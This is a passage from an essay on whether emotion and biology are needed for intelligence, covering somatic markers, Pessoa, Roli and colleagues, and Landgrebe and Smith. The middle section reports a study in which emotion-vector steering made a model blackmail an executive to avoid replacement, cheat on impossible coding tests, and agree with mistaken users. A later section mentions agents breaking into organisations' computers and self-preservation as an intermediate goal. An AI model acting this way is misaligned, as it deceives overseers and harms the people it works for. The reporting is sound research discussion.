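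The same researchers found that these patients could learn which of two choices was rewarded, but had trouble switching when the rewards were reversed. In an earlier study of this kind, patients with damage in a similar area could say that the rewards had changed but kept choosing as before. E.V.R.'s perfect score on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to change their approach, suggests that the trouble is specific to rewards and penalties. In both reversal studies, patients who found switching harder also had more difficulty in daily life.

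Dunn and colleagues concluded that the theory needed more evidence "to remain tenable", though they found reasonable support for its account of the brain regions involved. The patients are still a good reason to think that knowing what is best and choosing it depend on partly different processes. It is much less certain that feedback from the body connects the two.

### Value estimates in machines

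Bechara and colleagues wrote in 1994 that a somatic marker gives an imagined outcome a "value mark". Reinforcement learning programs use something similar, a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from an action or situation.

A very simple program could play the Iowa game by keeping the average result for each deck and updating it after every card:

new average = old average + (latest result − old average) ÷ number of cards from that deck

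Suppose the program has taken nine cards from deck B and won $100 each time, so its average is $100. The tenth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, a net result of −$1,150. The new average is 100 + (−1,150 − 100) ÷ 10, or −$25. If the program usually picks the deck with the highest average but sometimes tries the others, it will start with A and B, as people do, and later move to C and D, without needing a body or having any feelings that anyone would recognise.

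The program could also make the patients' mistake. If it calculated the averages correctly but chose decks based on how they had performed at the start, it would keep choosing B even though its records showed that B was a bad deck.

Value estimates can also reduce the number of options a machine has to consider, as Damasio proposes somatic markers do for people. If a board game allows 30 moves at every turn, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences for the next four moves. A program that uses value estimates to keep only the three most promising moves at each turn has to examine 3⁴, or 81, sequences. It will sometimes discard a good move, as people sometimes dismiss a good idea because it feels wrong.

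A list of averages covers only part of Damasio's theory. He also thinks that markers help people keep an option in mind and pay attention to it. The card game is easy for a program partly because every card comes with an exact amount of money. A person choosing a business partner may wait years for the result, which won't be a number.

### Pessoa's case for emotional robots

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa would consider value estimates of this kind too limited. He argues that the brain has no separate emotional part that could be removed or added. The amygdala, for example, is best known for its role in fear, but it also affects what people notice and remember, and it exchanges signals with much of the cortex. In a 2017 paper excerpted on MindBlog (2017), Pessoa writes that an intelligent robot would need more than a mechanism that pushes decisions one way or another. Emotion and motivation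 should influence every component of the robot, and every component should influence them in turn.

However, shared brain networks do not show that emotion and reasoning need each other. A phone uses the same processor for maps and music, and damage to the processor would affect both, but either program works without the other. Pessoa's argument also requires that emotion does something useful that reasoning would otherwise lack. He says emotion determines how important things are to the person or robot.

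One of Pessoa's examples is a car that breaks down in the desert. A sense of urgency would make the driver look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018), a blog post about Pessoa's argument, finds his examples unconvincing. The objection seems right in this case. A planner that knows the water will run out in six hours can reject an eight-hour repair without any sense of urgency. But it has to recognise that the water matters, and in an unfamiliar situation thousands of facts might matter. Pessoa could reply that brains use emotion to pick out the few that do.

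Even so, he does not think an intelligent robot is impossible, since he is describing how to build one. He means that the robot's whole system has to take account of what is important, not that it needs an "add on" to report its feelings. Engineers could in principle build such a system.

Pessoa goes further in *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling* and doubts that "true intelligence" can exist without emotion. He means the kind that people recognise as intelligence, not the kind that wins at chess or Go. This makes resemblance to people part of the test, so a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without being intelligent in Pessoa's sense.

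### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Language models learn to predict text written by people, and some representation of anger or fear makes it easier to predict what an angry customer or a frightened child will say next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

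The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed each story. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions, leaving what was distinctive about that emotion's stories. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations. The result for each emotion was a list of numbers called a vector.

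To check that the vectors captured more than vocabulary, the researchers changed only the numbers in a message. In one example, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and wanted more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The vectors also had a structure similar to the one psychologists find in human emotions, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions at opposite ends of the main dimension. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the model learned from human writing.

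They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does by steering it, which means adding a small multiple of a vector to the activations or subtracting it. In one test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one often recognised such tests and so seldom attempted blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a program that added up long lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could cheat with a shortcut that worked on the test lists but would fail on others.

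| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" increased | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" reduced | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" reduced | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" increased | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when "desperate" was strongly reduced and about 70% when it was strongly increased. One would also expect a person to cheat more when desperate. In the example given, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. Damasio's markers can likewise influence people who do not notice them.

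Increasing either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, which looks a little like the loss of a warning signal. Increasing "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so more of a pleasant emotion did not always improve its judgement. Reducing these emotions made it harsh.

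Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply subjective experience. They also describe important differences from human emotions, starting with the model's lack of a heartbeat or hormones. The same vectors represent emotions in the user, the assistant and characters in stories, whereas people feel emotions from a single point of view. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though they could not rule it out.

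The study comes from the company that makes the model, and it does not show that the model needs these representations to reason. Steering makes one emotion stronger or weaker, whereas a closer parallel to the Iowa patients would be a model with all its emotion vectors removed. If that model still solved mathematical problems but made foolish choices in long practical tasks, it would be good evidence that emotion concepts play a similar role in the model and in people. If it did everything as well as before, emotion concepts would look like a by-product of learning from people.

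Even so, the results weaken the idea that AI developers are building reason without emotion. Nobody designed an emotional system for Claude, but training on human text produced representations of emotion that affect its choices. This is closer to the integrated design Pessoa recommends than to a separate emotional module, although emotion is far from influencing every part of the system.

### Whether the function is enough

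The evidence that good judgement requires emotion concerns what emotion does, such as marking options as good or bad, directing attention and changing behaviour when circumstances change. Even if emotion is necessary for good judgement in humans, machines may be able to do the same things by other means. The card-playing program does a small part of this, and the representations in Claude may do more.

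The gambling experiments cannot establish that a creature must actually feel emotions for them to play their full role in reasoning, because they measure choices and sweat, and a player's score would be the same with or without any feeling behind it. In Damasio's own theory, the brain can simulate a bodily reaction, so a marker does not require the body to react at that moment. People may still need a real body to learn what to simulate, as a supporter of the theory could argue, but it would take further evidence to show that a machine could not learn the same things without one.

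E.V.R. kept his memory, general knowledge and skill at set problems after losing much of his normal emotional response, so these abilities can be separated from emotion to a considerable extent, even in a human brain. But he could no longer run his own life, and a machine with the same weakness would not be superior to people in virtually all domains.

Giving a machine that ability may be difficult. People have evolved reactions such as pain, fear and embarrassment, which let them notice that something has gone wrong long before they know the final result. Developers have to find substitutes, for instance in human writing or in people's ratings of a model's answers. These are much less exact than the dollar amounts in a card game, and a machine that learns from ratings may learn to please the people who give them.

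## The argument that only living things have goals

Emotion helps people to recognise what matters to them. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) trace this ability to the need of every living thing to keep itself alive. A computer program has no such need, so they argue that nothing matters to it and that it therefore cannot find new uses for things as organisms do. They conclude that no system equivalent to a Turing machine can achieve AGI, even if it controls a robot.

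The argument applies only to machines that run algorithms. Roli and colleagues leave open whether engineers could build an AGI from living cells. They accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", but they set a demanding standard for AGI, which includes common sense, coping with ambiguity and choosing one's own goals.

### From staying alive to having goals

A living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes speed up chemical reactions that supply what the cell needs to make more enzymes and repair its membrane. This mutual dependence is called organizational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it lacks this closure because it does not make its own wax. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the idea.

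Once an organism can sense and respond to its surroundings, some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin has goals in this sense, although it has no nervous system and presumably no awareness.

AI researchers use the word "agent" more loosely, for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Roli and colleagues object that a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so its actions do not come from the history of its own internal organization. A commenter in the online forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's trained parameters are such a history. This seems right, since two networks of the same design can answer the same question differently because they had different training. The remaining difference is that, unlike a program, an organism makes and repairs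 its own parts.

### The engine block and the coconut

An affordance is something an object or situation allows a particular agent to do. A screwdriver is meant for screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, serve as a tractor chassis, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners.

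Roli and colleagues build their argument on such examples:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on what people want and what else is at hand.
2. One use does not follow from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight tells you nothing about coconuts.
3. An algorithm can work only with the properties and relations its programmers have given it, and with whatever follows from them.
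4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use, while an organism can.

The first premise is plausible, but it applies to people as much as to machines. People find new uses without a complete list of them, so the lack of one is not in itself an obstacle.

Roli and colleagues also accept that a program could work out how to crack coconuts on an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. This is a large concession, because none of those facts is about using engine blocks on coconuts, and a person might well reason in the same way. A system with enough general knowledge of materials could find an enormous number of uses for objects that nobody had thought of.

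### Does a learning machine have a fixed list?

The third premise fits older planning programs, whose programmers listed every type of object and action. A learning robot can start with much less, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image and the possible positions of its joints. Suppose its arm has seven joints with 100 positions each and moves ten times a second. In one minute it can make any of 100⁴²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁴⁰⁰, sequences of movements. That set is fixed in advance, but it contains nearly everything the arm could do with an engine block in a minute, including uses that have no name.

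The difficulty is finding the useful sequences. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and happens to bump into the block. They ask how it could know that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "move to the left" will not. If the robot can't tell whether each step brings it closer to opening a coconut, it can succeed only by luck.

Suppose the task takes four steps, and a random movement has a one in 1,000 chance of being the right next step. A robot that learns only at the end whether it succeeded needs about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, attempts. At one a second, that takes more than 30,000 years. A robot that recognises each correct step needs about 4,000 attempts, or 67 minutes. Recognising progress therefore makes a large difference, and what the robot has learned about other objects can help it do so. Roli and colleagues show that blind search is hopeless, but they do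 not show that a machine is limited to it.

They answer the objection from deep learning by arguing that although a neural network may have no explicit list of categories, its design and training define one implicitly, and its designers choose the measure of success. They take the same view of Avida, a simulation in which digital "organisms" evolve and sometimes become parasites on one another. The parasitism may surprise an observer, but they say the possibility was already implicit in the simulation's rules.

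But "implicit" then covers everything a system could ever do, including things its designers never imagined. By that standard, one could say that everything a crow does is implicit in the laws of physics and the crow's history. Roli and colleagues would disagree, because they think life creates possibilities nobody can state beforehand. That claim is the point in dispute, and the Avida example cannot settle it.

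Roli and colleagues give a clearer example of what a machine might miss, a riddle in which the answer to each line is the number of closed loops in its digits. An 8 has two loops, and 0, 6 and 9 have one each, so 8096 gives 5. They use the riddle to show the value of switching from an algebraic view to a visual one. With enough examples, a program could solve algebraically for the value of each digit and get the right answers without detecting any loops. But if the next line contained the letter B, this program would have no answer, while a person who had seen the pattern would count two loops in the letter. A program that learned from pictures of the digits might find the loops, so the failure comes from how the first program represents the problem, and not necessarily from its being an algorithm.

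### Knowing what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the argument further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They distinguish a "small world", such as a game of chess, where the problem is well defined, from the "large world" in which organisms live, where an indefinite number of things might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem in a large world, it has to pick out the few things that do matter, a process they call relevance realization.

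They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process. A program could search for the relevant features, but it would first need a set of candidates. Choosing those candidates is another problem of relevance, which needs its own candidates, and so on for ever. Rules of thumb do not help, because the program must first recognise which kind of situation it is in. Even a fixed set of 1,000 facts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations that might be the relevant ones.

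This regress would defeat organisms too if they had to reason their way out of it. By Jaeger and colleagues' own account, bacteria respond to sugar because of countless generations of trial and error, not because they work out that it matters. Training may end the regress for a machine in a similar way. When a language model reads 1,000 words, it calculates how much weight to give each word in context, rather than examining every combination of them. Training has shaped how it calculates those weights.

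Jaeger and colleagues reply that even when a program learns from unlabelled data, a programmer has indirectly framed the problem for it. They also see an important difference between training and evolution, because evolution works on creatures that already maintain themselves. That difference is real, but it concerns where an ability comes from and does not show that training cannot produce the same ability.

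They accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, but claim that it will always miss some part of the process. Whether this rules out superintelligence depends on how large that part is, which they do not estimate. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's theorem, and remark that statements about numbers that the usual theory can neither prove nor disprove are exceedingly rare in practice. They add that researchers can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed, although this process never ends. If the behaviour that algorithms miss is equally rare, a machine could match people at almost everything.

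### Can goals come from training?

Jaeger, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Jaeger and colleagues add that true motivation requires precariousness, since an organism that stops looking after itself dies. Others can impose a motivation on a machine, but in their view it cannot have one of its own.

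Bruiger (2018) similarly argues in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* that an organism's main product is itself, while a machine makes something for its owner. He concludes that an AI has only its programmers' priorities unless it becomes truly autonomous, which he considers conceivable.

Self-maintenance may well explain how creatures with goals first appeared. But people now have many goals that do nothing for their survival, and a hunger striker pursues one that threatens it. Jaeger and colleagues allow for this, because they treat staying alive as only the minimum standard of what is good for an organism. Still, if goals can have so little to do with survival, we need a further reason to think that only something whose goals originated in self-maintenance can pursue goals well.

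Training produces behaviour that is at least goal-directed. A chess program trained to win chooses moves that lead to checkmate and adjusts when its opponent plays unexpectedly. It is reasonable to ask whether the program wants to win, but the answer doesn't affect how well it plays.

Trained systems also do not always follow their developers' priorities. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. This shows that a machine can choose intermediate goals that nobody gave it. It is not clear evidence that the agents had final goals of their own, because they may have been pursuing an assigned task by unacceptable means. Russell's point about being switched off suggests that self-preservation could be an intermediate goal. A machine might then try to survive because it has a goal, which reverses the order in organisms, whose goals come from the need to survive.

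### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company. The first edition of their book appeared in 2022. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, reviewed it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). The core of the argument, as he presents it, is this:

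1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

The behaviour of a complex system, in this sense, depends on more than its last one or two steps, and averaging that behaviour over time or space loses information. Landgrebe and Smith say that no known mathematics can predict such a system well enough for engineers to rely on the predictions.

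Rapaport rejects the second step. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. AI needs to reach the range of human ability, and it may do so by other means. The same objection applies to Stiefel and Coggan's energy estimate.

He also finds a gap in the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith discuss existing mathematical models, but do not prove that nobody could invent a better kind. Smith seems to allow for this in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He adds, "We are not holding our breath." On his view AGI is therefore very unlikely, but his claim is about present mathematics and does not prove that AGI will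 always be impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded a perfect copy of the mind. They argue that our mathematics cannot adequately model any complex system, even the one that lets a hungry parrot deal with a new situation. They think this limit is permanent, because mathematics describes regularities and complex systems behave irregularly.

The third step is doubtful even if they are right about that. People can build things whose behaviour they cannot predict. One example is a program that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a billion ruins the prediction after about 30 steps. The program is easy to write, but its value after 100 steps cannot be predicted from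 a starting value measured to nine decimal places.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an engineer must know that a machine will do its job, and this program has no job. But engineers can also learn whether a machine does its job by testing it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without a theory of genetics, by keeping the seed of the plants that did well. AI developers likewise train a model and then measure what it can do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that tests of a machine need not be mathematical. Their example is tyres, because they say no mathematical model describes how tyres brake.

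Testing gives less assurance than a reliable model, because a system can fail in a situation nobody tested. This is a good reason to worry about safety, but not a reason to think the system cannot exist. Rapaport similarly argues that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers don't meet either. He would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do.

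Language provides a test of the argument. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith hold that no source of data could provide adequate training for conversation. The number of possible conversations is indeed vast, since eight turns can go 10²⁴ ways if every remark allows 1,000 sensible replies. But chatbots now converse fluently after training on a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because they learn patterns that carry over to new conversations.

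Landgrebe and Smith maintain in the second edition that their arguments already apply to models such as ChatGPT. They say that these models only calculate likely sequences of symbols, understand nothing, and cannot meet a person's deeper psychological needs in conversation. All of this could be true of a machine that people find useful to talk to. This objection also differs from the claim that adequate training is impossible.

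### Would evidence from 2026 count?

Roli and colleagues quote Andrew Wiles, who described his work on proving Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next room. They conclude that such insights are not algorithmic. Claude's recent part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis counts against this, because either Claude had some of these insights or a machine can do much of the work without them.

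Dettmers's bioinformatics experiment is closer to the problem of relevance because, by his account, he let the AI agent choose its research problem. He asked it to look for one, but choosing a worthwhile question is among the things Jaeger and colleagues say an algorithm cannot do by itself.

Other evidence is more favourable to the argument. GPT-6 Astra is much less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, perhaps because long tasks give a system more chances to meet something unexpected or lose track of what matters. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to misjudge what its user wants, which also looks like a failure to recognise what is relevant. LeCun's example of self-driving cars is similar evidence from the physical world.

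None of these results comes from a robot improvising with unfamiliar tools, which would be the fairest test of the engine-block argument. Researchers could give people and robots the same odd collection of objects and a series of unusual jobs, making sure that the robots' training had never paired any of the objects with any of the jobs. If the robots did as well as the people, most of us would say that they had found new affordances.

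Roli and colleagues probably would not accept the robots' behaviour as evidence that they can improvise. They write that when a machine surprises us, it has still only deduced its behaviour from what it was given, and they would presumably say the same of the robots. Yet they accept that New Caledonian crows can improvise because the crows solve puzzles in several steps. They need a reason other than behaviour to treat the robots differently, and they give the reason that crows are alive.

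They consider the possibility that no experiment could distinguish a sophisticated imitation from a true agent, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that it makes sense of agency instead of explaining it away. Those may be good reasons to accept it as a theory of life, but neither shows that there is any task at which a machine must do worse than a person.

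### Capability without a self

Some writers who stress the importance of biology do not expect it to limit what machines can do. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, thinks that AI may surpass people on almost every measure. But he argues that because it will lack a central nervous system, it will never feel pain or love or fully understand the harm it does. He sees this as a reason not to put AI in charge.

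Landgrebe and Smith similarly agree that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but deny that it is more intelligent, because it cannot solve new kinds of problem. Gardels, in *Human Intelligence Can’t Be Transferred To Machines*, writes that if human intelligence is based in biology, then "by definition" it cannot be transferred to a machine. Definitions like this can rule out machine intelligence, but they don't make a machine any worse at a task. A machine could therefore meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without a self or desires.

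A machine without goals of its own could still be less capable if people had to tell it what to do at every step, because it would work no faster than they could give instructions. But a machine given one broad goal, such as curing a disease, can work out many of the smaller goals for itself, as AI agents already do to some extent. Many excellent medical researchers also work on a disease that someone else chose.
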